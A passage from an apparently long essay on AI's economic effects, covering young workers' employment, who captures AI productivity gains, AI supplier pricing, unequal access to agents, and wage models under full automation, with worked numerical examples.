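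They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

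The shortfall comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this distinction from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. It is close enough to the difference between an autonomous agent and an adviser for the pattern to support the model, though the two aren't the same, since a person can ask a chatbot to write a whole report and then decide what to do with it.

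The model matches the payroll records less well on how firms adjust. It has no unemployment, so AI can hurt people only by lowering their pay, but the records show fewer jobs and little change in base pay. The difference may arise partly because people who don't get these jobs take worse ones. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures each college major's exposure to AI by the occupations its recent graduates usually enter. In the Census Bureau's version of the paper, the most exposed graduates' employment fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13% at the start of their careers, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors. A payroll study of the jobs they failed to get would show fewer workers but not lower wages.

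*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), an analysis for the investment firm Apollo, found slower pay growth in highly exposed occupations but no detectable effect on employment, the reverse of what the payroll study found. The slowdown was largest for the lowest earners and not significant for the top earners, which is the pattern expected from basic autonomous AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that exposure to AI does not appear to be driving the weak job market for young graduates.

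Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But the gap persists when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. High interest rates also wouldn't explain why the decline is concentrated among young workers in occupations where AI replaces tasks. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody yet knows how large a part.

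### The missing office jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), estimates that 1.5 million white-collar jobs are "missing" in the United States. The country has about 31.9 million such jobs, but would have about 33.4 million if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

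The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which agrees with the payroll study. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but almost unchanged across the broader economy.

Of these studies, this one provides the weakest evidence that AI is the cause. The 1.5 million is the gap between the actual number of jobs and an extended trend line, so anything that slowed office hiring after 2019 would add to it. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Starting the trend in a different year would also change the number. The figures for entry-level job advertisements are more informative because they compare industries that use AI heavily with the rest, but those industries may differ in other ways.

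None of this research tests the model's central prediction, that the same AI has opposite effects on inequality depending on whether it is allowed to act alone. In November 2025 slides for the Bank of Spain, Ide and Talamàs suggest that studies of AI reach different conclusions about who benefits because they don't hold its autonomy constant. Researchers could test the prediction by giving the same AI system to many similar firms, letting it act alone in some and only advise in others, and tracking pay and hiring for several years. They would also have to follow the people the firms decided not to hire, who may lose the most.

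## Who captures the gains when people control the tools

Even if people direct every AI system, most of them may gain little from it. A design studio can decide how its staff use AI, yet the extra money may still go to its clients or its AI supplier. Ide and Talamàs mostly leave this problem out by assuming full competition. In real markets, some sellers have no close rival, and some workers and customers have no alternative.

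### One gain, four possible winners

Suppose a studio employs one designer, who completes 50 projects a year that sell for $2,000 each. Of the $100,000 in sales, $80,000 pays the designer and $20,000 covers the studio's other costs and a normal profit. A new AI tool then doubles the designer's output. The tool costs its supplier $5,000 a year to provide, and clients would buy all 100 projects at the old price. The gain is $95,000 a year, which is the $100,000 of extra work minus the cost of the tool. The table shows who gets it.

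| | Before the tool | Designer is hard to replace | Studio is hard to replace | Tool is hard to replace | Nobody is hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per project | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,050 |
| Sales | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $105,000 |
| Designer's pay | $80,000 | $175,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Studio's share | $20,000 | $20,000 | $115,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
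| Fee for the tool | none | $5,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Clients' saving | none | none | none | none | $95,000 |

The designer directs the tool in every case, so control doesn't explain who gets the gain. If the designer has a rare skill and other studios are bidding for it, the studio must pass on the gain or lose the designer. If designers are plentiful but clients depend on the studio, perhaps because it holds all their old files, the studio keeps the gain. If only one company makes the tool and no studio can compete without it, that company can charge almost everything the tool is worth. If everyone has alternatives, studios undercut each other until clients get the whole gain.

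The tool can also change who is hard to replace. Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, points out that expertise earns a premium only if it is necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median American controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380, because far fewer people can do the controller's job. If the design tool lets beginners produce equally good work, the salary of $175,000 won't last. If clients want fewer than twice as many projects, some designers will lose their jobs, as the accountants did.

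Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) study a similar chain in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*. One AI provider serves two competing firms, which adapt its model with their own data and sell the result to consumers. When computing gets cheaper, the provider and the consumers both gain, but the two firms may earn less. Policies that make the firms compete harder on quality have the same pattern of winners and losers. The paper's economic model has only one provider, so it can't be used to judge how much power AI suppliers have when they compete.

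### How much AI suppliers can charge

A supplier that charges more than it costs to run its model isn't necessarily earning rent, because it also has to recover the cost of training. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) states the condition for training a model as

(p − c) × U ≥ F,

where p is the price per unit of use, c the running cost, U the expected use over the model's lifetime (with later use discounted), and F the one-time training cost. Suppose the design tool costs $3,000 per user per year to run and cost $2 billion to train. If the supplier expects to sell a million one-year subscriptions, it needs $2,000 from each for training, and a fee of $5,000 contains no rent. If a better tool appears after only half a million subscriptions, it needs $7,000 from each.

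Competition seems to drive prices down quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that pace, a $100,000 fee would fall to about $7,700 in a year. A summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), adds that the cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that suppliers may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

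Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline in list prices per token, the fragments of text by which suppliers bill. After adjusting for capability, Zhu estimates that prices fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%, and did not fall at all in the last six months. The data don't establish that the cost of a completed task fell, though they cover too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's result.

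Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the studies measure. Emberson and Roodman's figure applies to a customer who is content with last year's performance and switches to the cheapest model that now provides it. Zhu looks at all the models on sale, where new models tend to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass. A studio that always buys the newest model therefore gets more for its money, but its bill may not shrink.

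Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put further pressure on suppliers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Other measures give longer lags. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they can see. AI companies may also have better models they haven't released.

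Few companies can afford to build the leading models, which limits competition. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

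But size has not yet made Anthropic very profitable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for an employee donation programme, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%. Price cuts and discounts reduced its quarter-on-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million. The company blamed the loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long-term contracts. So part of what a studio pays for AI goes to the owners of the computers, who may currently be harder to replace than the AI developer.

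### Why the best model can still earn a premium

Cheap access to an older model limits what suppliers can charge for a better one, but doesn't force them to sell it at cost. Suppose every studio can use an open-weight tool that doubles a designer's output for $5,000 a year, and competition has therefore pushed the price of a project down to $1,050. A supplier then launches a tool that lets a designer complete 120 projects a year instead of 100. A studio that uses it sells $126,000 of work and, after paying the designer and its other costs, has $26,000 left for the tool. The supplier can therefore charge up to $21,000 more than the open tool costs. That is far less than the $95,000 it could collect as the only supplier, but still adds up to a lot of money across many studios.

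The premium lasts only until an open model catches up, perhaps three months later. But a supplier with a better model ready by then can charge a premium again. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in perpetual catch-up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. It counts only four substantial providers of closed models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread in repetitive work, while closed labs could pull ahead by training on feedback from their users.

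Open models are not free to use either, because they need computers and people who can set them up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, puts the price of the best one at 60% of the leading closed model's. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they appear because the leading companies also keep reducing the cost of any given level of performance.

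A slightly better AI tool can be worth far more in a contest than in routine work. Suppose two studios compete for a $100,000 contract, and the better tool raises one studio's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The tool is worth $10,000 to that studio for this contract alone. A nearly free older tool doesn't help the other studio much, because both studios can use it. Open models will therefore probably do more to hold down the price of routine bookkeeping than the price of AI for lawsuits, financial trading or competitive bids.

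### When everyone has an agent

*Agentic Inequality*, first published in 2025, examines what such contests could mean for ordinary people. Sharp and colleagues distinguish three ways people's access to agents can be unequal. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all, which depends on price, language, skills and the law. Quality includes an agent's intelligence, its reliability and the outside systems it can use. An intelligent agent without access to a company's booking system can give advice but can't book anything. Quantity is how many agents a person or firm can run at once.

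They argue that agents differ from earlier tools in two ways. Someone with many agents can delegate work as if directing a large staff. Agents can also compete directly with each other, so a person can lose money in a negotiation because the other side has a better agent, whereas a neighbour's better washing machine does no harm to anyone else's laundry.

Suppose a freelance designer would accept $6,000 for a project and a company would pay up to $10,000. If equally good AI agents negotiate for them, they might settle on $8,000. Then the company gets a better agent, which uses data from thousands of similar contracts to estimate that the designer would accept much less than that. They settle on $6,500. The designer's agent is as good as before, but the designer earns $1,500 less. If the company can also run 50 agents, it can bargain with 50 designers at once and hire the cheapest.

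In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite preliminary research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Tomašev and colleagues expect the effect to grow if agents negotiate far more often than people do, since small advantages would add up.

In a job search, simply sending more applications could improve a person's chances. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, each person's agent sends ten applications, and every application has the same chance of success. Everyone has about a 10% chance of a job. If the richest 100 people each pay for enough agents to send 50 applications, they send 5,000 of the 14,000 applications and can expect about 36 of the jobs. The other 900 people share 64 jobs, and their chances fall to about 7%. Employers could prevent this by limiting applications or relying more on interviews.

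Sharp and colleagues note that very similar agents produce overlapping results, so each extra one may add little. A basic agent may also be good enough for many purposes. Someone who uses one to claim a tax refund loses nothing if a richer person has a better one, as long as the tax office pays everyone what they are owed.

### Workers who build AI and workers who compete with it

AI can also divide workers from one another. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people make the AI, and sorts workers by role instead of level of knowledge. Substitutable workers, such as translators and routine coders, do tasks that AI can also do. Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, build AI but are also useful in other industries. A third group, which includes nurses and teachers, neither builds AI nor competes with it.

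While firms use both AI and substitutable workers for the same tasks, a worker can't earn more than the AI that would do the same work. An engineer's pay, by contrast, depends on how much AI the engineer can build. If only engineers build AI, and one engineer can build enough to do the work of A substitutable workers, the engineer earns A times as much as each of them. More generally, the ratio of the two wages is

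w_C / w_S = (AΦ)^(1/α),

where A is productivity in building AI, α is the complementary workers' share in building it, and Φ is a constant that depends on α. The table uses Jackson and Kanik's example of three equally large groups in which only engineers build AI, with everyone's pay set to start at $60,000.

| Workers' worth of AI one engineer can build | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' pay | $60,000 | $83,000 | $111,000 |
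| Nurses' and teachers' pay | $60,000 | $62,000 | $70,000 |
| Substitutable workers' pay | $60,000 | $42,000 | $28,000 |
| Total output (start = 100) | 100 | 104 | 116 |

Pay for nurses and teachers rises in line with total output, pay for engineers rises much more, and substitutable workers lose more than half their pay. The model measures wages by what they can buy, so these figures already include the benefit of cheaper goods.

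Retraining as an engineer helps the people who do it but doesn't narrow the pay gap between engineers and workers AI can replace. More engineers build more AI, which lowers both groups' pay in the same proportion. The gap stops growing only if AI companies also need the replaceable workers, for instance to test AI systems. In that case, those workers' pay starts to rise with total output once AI has taken over all their old tasks.

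The government could make everyone better off by taxing the engineers and giving the money to substitutable workers. In the last column of the table, a 29% tax on the engineers' pay would bring those workers back to $60,000 and leave the engineers with about $79,000, assuming the tax doesn't make anyone work less.

A monopoly supplier would charge more for AI and sell less of it. Workers whom AI can replace would therefore lose less, but engineers would gain less and the economy would produce less. The market power that lets a supplier take the studio's gain could also protect a translator's job for longer.

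The main weakness of Jackson and Kanik's model is that it leaves out compute. It treats engineers as the scarce input to AI, so they collect most of the gain, whereas in Ide and Talamàs's model most of the extra output goes to the owners of compute. Anthropic's accounts suggest that engineers and compute both matter, so Jackson and Kanik probably overstate how much of the gain goes to wages. Engineers may also not remain complements to AI, now that it writes most of the code at some AI companies.

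### How the gains could spread

There is also a good case that AI will spread its gains widely. Autor argues that computers made information easy to get, which raised the value of the professionals who decide what to do with it. AI could reverse this by guiding people with less training through some of the decisions that doctors, lawyers and software engineers now make. More people could do well-paid work, and professionals would lose some of the monopoly power that keeps their services expensive.

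People would still need some training. Autor calls this outcome attainable but doesn't predict it. He was writing in early 2024 and expected AI mainly to advise and coach people, so his argument applies less well to agents that can do the whole job.

Small firms could gain too. Suppose agents can find clients, draw up contracts and send invoices for $2,000 a year, while the studio keeps $20,000 for the same work. At $1,050 a project, a designer who leaves to work alone earns $98,000 after paying for the agents and the design tool, up from $80,000 at the studio. Designers who stay could also ask for a raise by threatening to leave. If many designers went independent, competition could push the price of a project down to about $870, which would benefit clients.

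The savings from AI can come out of someone else's pay. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said AI now does work they used to give to a coworker or contractor. Large firms could also use their data and greater number of agents to widen their lead over smaller firms. Sharp and colleagues consider both outcomes possible.

Lower prices reach even people who never use AI, provided that sellers compete. Sharp and colleagues warn that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without explicit agreement, though shoppers' agents could counter this by comparing offers. The benefit can also arrive slowly. Autor notes that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising after the Industrial Revolution raised productivity.

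The benefit of lower prices depends on what people buy and whether they keep their income. Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year, a tenth of it on services whose price AI cuts in half. It saves $2,500. That is all gain for a nurse whose pay hasn't changed, but it makes up about a seventh of the loss for a translator whose pay has fallen by $18,000.

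## Wages when AI can do all valuable work

A translator who loses work to AI can retrain for something AI does badly. Each advance in AI leaves fewer such jobs, and none would remain if AI could do all valuable work. Even then, wages would not necessarily fall to zero. The reason is easier to see if we start with AI that replaces only part of what people do.

### When AI replaces part of the work

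The effect on pay depends on how easily firms can use AI instead of people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI, firms reduce their ratio of labour to AI by σ%. They switch to AI only a little when σ is 0.5 and much more when it is 5.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, puts this into a standard production function, a formula for what an economy produces from its inputs:

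Y = K^α × [H^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here Y is output, H is hours of human work, a is the amount of AI and φ is its productivity. K is all other capital, such as buildings and machinery, and α is the share of income that goes to it.

More AI lowers the labour share if σ is above 1. AI gets cheaper as it becomes plentiful, but firms buy so much more of it that they spend more on AI relative to wages. Wages themselves fall only if σ is above 1/α, which is about 3 because Yango sets α at 0.33. The table shows the effect of 10% more AI in an economy where labour starts with 53% of income and AI with 14%. The middle column is Yango's own case, and the others apply the same formulas.

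| Change after 10% more AI | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +1.38% | +1.38% | +1.38% |
| Labour share | +2.06% | −1.03% | −1.65% |
| Wage | +3.44% | +0.35% | −0.27% |

If working hours don't change, the percentage change in wages is roughly the percentage change in output plus the percentage change in labour's share of it. At σ = 2, workers get a slightly smaller share of a larger total, and their wages rise. At σ = 5, their share shrinks faster than output grows, so wages fall.

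Other capital matters because workers and AI have to share it. When more AI uses the same offices and factories, an extra hour of work adds less to output. If α were 0.5, wages would start to fall at an elasticity of 2. Firms can eventually build more offices, which would soften the fall, but they can't make more land.

Yango considers an elasticity above 3 implausible, because most estimates for capital and labour are between 0.4 and 0.7 and even the high ones reach only about 1.3. But those estimates come from older kinds of capital, much of which needed people to operate it. An agent that keeps a company's books by itself is a much closer substitute for an accountant than a spreadsheet is, and direct estimates for AI are scarce.

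### A smaller share of a larger total

The American labour share was falling long before AI could have been the cause. It fell from 66.2% of nonfarm business income in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a further fall. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks recent US productivity gains also predate AI.

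*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. Hourly pay is output per hour multiplied by the labour share. A worker who produces $100 an hour and receives 60% of it earns $60. If automation cuts the share to 57%, the worker earns more if output rises above about $105 an hour.

One paper proves that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that maximises the wage depends only on capital per hour of work. It estimates that the actual share is above this level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. By its calculation, the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other countries as a group, the share rose slightly after 1995, which the paper estimates slowed wage growth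 by about 6%.

These figures come from fitting a production function to historical data, so they are less certain than the wage growth itself. They also depend on the assumption that technology or investment caused labor's share to fall. As Autor and Kausik acknowledge, if companies instead used market power to take a larger share of income, the fall in labor's share would lower wages directly. The data come from decades when nearly all production still needed people.

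### Work measured in compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens when production no longer needs people. His two main assumptions are that a finite amount of compute can eventually replace a person in any kind of work, with machines handling the physical part, and that total compute grows without limit.

The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

X = L + Q/c,

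where L is the work people do, Q is the compute that firms assign to it, and c is the compute needed to replace one person. If c is 2, six units of compute do as much as three people.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if, when the amount of it stays fixed, either output can't keep growing or the work's value rises without limit. Likely examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Work is supplementary if neither happens. He suggests hospitality, design, customer support and, possibly, academic economics as examples.

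Firms eventually automate every bottleneck. If only people maintain power lines while compute does more and more of everything else, maintenance limits growth across the whole economy, because the number of people is fixed. Maintenance therefore becomes ever more valuable. The amount of compute needed to do it is finite, so at some point maintenance is worth more than that compute, and firms automate it.

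The formula for output follows most simply if all work is a bottleneck. A person whose replacement would take c units of compute saves the economy c units, which can do something else. The economy therefore produces as much as it would with no people and that much extra compute. If H is all human work measured this way, and doubling all resources doubles output, then

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is now total compute and A is what one more unit of compute adds to output. A person earns A × c, the value of the compute they save. If human work is worth H in total, the labour share is H/(Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows.

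For example, suppose there are ten workers, replacing each one would take one unit of compute, and a unit of compute produces $50,000 a year.

| Units of compute | Output | Total wages | Pay per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $550,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 | 91% |
| 10 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| 100 | $5,500,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | $50,500,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 | 1% |

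Output grows about 92-fold, but nobody's pay changes because anyone who wants more of a worker's skills can use compute instead. Before full automation, growth made those skills scarcer and raised workers' pay.

Firms may never automate some supplementary work, but this doesn't help wages much. A hotel would keep a human receptionist only if the receptionist cost less than the compute that could replace them. *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the survival of such work as the main prediction of Restrepo's paper, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work will never be automated.

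Better software can also change pay. If the compute needed to replace a person fell by half in every occupation, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, and wages would stay the same. If it fell by half only for accountants, their pay would fall by nearly half, unless they could move to other work.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. On these figures, the computers equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The world has about eight billion people, so compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match human work. The comparison is very rough, because an AI system may need far less or far more compute than a brain to do the same job.

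### Why comparative advantage doesn't save the labour share

A common objection comes from the economist David Ricardo's theory of trade. Even a country that is worse at producing everything gains by specialising in what it is least bad at. People could similarly specialise in the work where AI's lead over them is smallest.

Suppose each client of an accounting firm pays $1,000 for one set of books and one tax return. A person can do 100 sets of books or ten returns a year, while a unit of compute can do 200 of either. AI is better at both, but its lead is much smaller in bookkeeping. With ten people and five units of compute, the firm can serve the most clients, 1,000, if the people do all the books and the AI does all the returns.

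Now the firm gets another 100 units of compute. If it used them only for tax returns, it would have thousands of extra returns without matching books. So AI starts doing books as well, and the firm serves 11,000 clients. The ten people still do 1,000 sets of books, and AI does the other 10,000.

A person who does 100 sets of books frees half a unit of compute. One unit can do both jobs for 100 clients, so the freed half can serve 50 more, which makes the person worth $50,000 a year to the firm. That value stays the same when the firm's compute grows from five units to 105, but the staff's share of sales falls from 50% to 4.5%.

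Comparative advantage therefore determines which work people do, but it doesn't make their pay grow with the economy. As Restrepo points out, Ricardo's theory doesn't require both countries to specialise. If one country is large enough, it produces both goods and sets their relative price.

### Why average pay could still be higher

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. His argument uses an imaginary "no-AGI zone", where some workers produce everything the old way. (AGI here means AI that can do all valuable work.)

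Suppose workers earned an average of $50,000 a year before AI. If a representative group of 100 moved into the zone, they would produce $5 million a year, as before. The rest of the economy would lose what those 100 people now earn, because in a competitive market a worker's pay equals what they add to output. If they earned less than $5 million in total, moving them would increase total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must earn at least $5 million.

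This guarantee covers only the average, so it could hold even if accountants lost, as long as electricians gained more. It also compares full automation with an economy that has no AI or computing. In *Discussion*, a reply to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

Restrepo's own model gives a reason for this doubt. When AI can do almost everything, people who can do the rest are scarce and may earn a large premium. That premium disappears once AI can do the rest too. Similarly, in Ide and Talamàs's model, the top expert's pay halves once AI can solve every problem.

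### If land and energy stay scarce

The no-AGI zone would need farms, buildings and electricity. If data centre owners outbid the zone for land and power, its workers could no longer produce what they used to, and the proof would fail. Thompson and colleagues add that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could also limit growth.

In Yango's formula, σ is infinite when AI is a perfect substitute for people, so wages fall if scarce resources earn any share of income. Suppose land and energy are in fixed supply and earn a tenth of income in the ten-worker example. As compute grows from 1 to 1,000 units, output and the income from land and energy both rise 58-fold, but wages fall by 36%.

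Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would still rise. But most of that gain would go to landowners, while tenants would earn less and pay higher rent. Cheap fusion power or new ways of growing food could prevent this, so wages depend heavily on whether AI expands these supplies as fast as it uses them.

### Whether compute can keep growing

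Thompson and colleagues are not convinced that compute will keep growing quickly. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Chips that do many calculations in parallel have kept improving for longer, but face the same physical limits. If efficiency stopped improving, ten times as much compute would cost about ten times as much.

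The labour share could become very small even without unlimited growth. In the ten-worker example it falls below 10% once there are more than 90 units of compute. Better algorithms lower the share just as more compute does, because they reduce the compute needed to replace each person. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to using 22,000 times as much compute to train language models. They expect algorithms to reach theoretical limits too, but nobody knows where those limits are.

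Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that investors will keep adding capital only if its earnings always exceed its loss in value plus the return savers require. Rapid progress makes this harder by quickly making last year's AI obsolete. This could ruin some investors, but the old equipment loses value because new equipment does the same work for less money, which makes adding compute cheaper. Albrecht's point about land is stronger, since a land shortage would reduce what each new unit of compute earns.

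### Whether some work will always need a person

Restrepo's result would reverse if even one bottleneck always needed people. Suppose the law required a person to check every client's accounts, and the firm's ten people could do 10,000 checks a year. The firm could then serve at most 10,000 clients a year, and any compute beyond what it needed to serve them would be worth nothing to it. The people who did the checks could demand most of the income.

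Roughly in answer to Restrepo, Catalini and colleagues argue that the economy will still need people to set AI's aims, verify its work and accept liability. In their model, unverified agents produce output that looks valuable but erodes the economy's real wealth. Human verification would keep the labour share high only if it stayed both essential and impossible to automate. Once AI checkers made fewer errors than people, a firm would need some other reason to keep paying for human checks.

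Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for whatever AI lacks. He imagines an AI therapist that is as skilled as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is always available, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human. Thompson and colleagues give a harder example, professional sport, where people pay to see human struggle. They accept that the economy can still grow without more athletes.

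They also doubted that AI would soon match people at applying unfamiliar rules. At the time, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, which tests that ability, was 16%, and the human average was 62%. Leading AI systems have since passed the human average. This doesn't establish that AI can replace people in all work, but the test results no longer support expecting a long delay.

### The way there

Restrepo's result describes an economy after automation is complete, but people may spend their whole careers in the transition. He describes two extreme paths through it. If AI can do a task but compute is scarce, firms automate the task gradually as compute becomes cheaper, and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful but AI can't yet do the task, firms automate it as soon as an algorithm can do it, and pay can drop suddenly.

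On the sudden path, workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn large premiums for a while. Lichtenberg compares them to construction workers on data centre projects, who earn about $81,800 a year, 32% more than those on other projects. A young electrician can't tell how long the premium will last, since it depends partly on how soon robots can do the wiring.

Thompson and colleagues expect people to keep doing some tasks for a long time because automating them costs too much. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of them for decades, even if automation costs fell by 50% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen much faster than that, though buying a model is only part of the cost of automating a job.

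### Three limits on automation

The economist Daniel Susskind argues that people would still have some paid work even if machines were more productive at every task. He describes three limits on automation, based on efficiency, preferences and morality. These limits differ greatly in how much income they could protect.

The efficiency limit is comparative advantage. There would still be jobs for people because it would be wasteful to leave them idle while they can do something useful. But under Restrepo's assumptions, their work can't earn more than the compute that would replace it. In the ten-worker example, the workers would earn $50,000 each, which together is 1% of total income. They would earn less if land were scarce, and Susskind himself warns that the wage might be too low to live on.

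A preference for human work could protect wages much more. People may want a human to do something because they admire the achievement, value something made by hand, or want sympathy from someone who can feel it. Chess is more popular than ever, even though computers play it far better than people. AI can't provide a human opponent at any price, so the cost of the compute needed to replace people no longer caps their pay in such work, and that pay could grow with the economy.

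Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild preference for human work could, in theory, lead people to spend most of their money on it. In its example, machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human work at most one, and the amount of human work is fixed at one unit per person. If each person has two units of machine-made goods, about 12% of spending goes to human work. That share rises to 52% with five units and 99% with ten, because by then people have so many machine-made goods that they hardly value another.

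The essay doesn't expect this to happen. Other things would also stay scarce, such as natural beaches and patented products, and people might never have enough of some machine-made goods, such as extra years of life. Time is scarce too, and people who spend an evening at a human concert give up some better machine-made entertainment. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of American GDP, and their wages less than 0.6%. Even at ten times their current share, these wages would be under 6% of GDP.

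That sector may be too narrow a guide. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas includes teaching, nursing, childcare and hospitality in a "relational sector", where the person providing the service is part of what customers buy. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas expects AI to make more people rich enough to spend this way, so the labour share might fall but not to zero. If people spent 30% of their income on such services, and two thirds of that paid for staff, the labour share would be 20%.

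But rich households buy these services while few good machine alternatives exist, so we can't tell from their spending how much they value the waiter and how much they value a good meal. Their preferences may also change as the alternatives improve. And a few stars could earn most of the money, as they do in music and sport.

The moral limit covers work that people think a human ought to do, such as sentencing criminals or deciding to fire a weapon. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 people about 940 occupations. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that Americans accepted automation in about 30% of the occupations today, and in 58% if AI were better and cheaper than a person. Harvard's D3 research institute reports that they rejected automation in a small group of occupations, including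 clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good the AI was.

The survey counts occupations rather than income, and people may not act as they say they would when the human service costs ten times as much. Susskind thinks moral objections will last only if they don't depend on results. Someone who wants human judges because they make fairer decisions has no reason to keep them once AI is fairer.

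If the protected occupations employed 5% of the workforce and paid each person the economy's average output per worker, these workers would receive 5% of total income. But as pay elsewhere fell behind, more people would compete for these jobs, and employers could offer less unless licences or public pay scales prevented it. Even a law that reserves sentencing for human judges doesn't determine how many judges a court must hire, or how long each must spend on a case that AI has already prepared.

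## Whether owning AI can replace being needed

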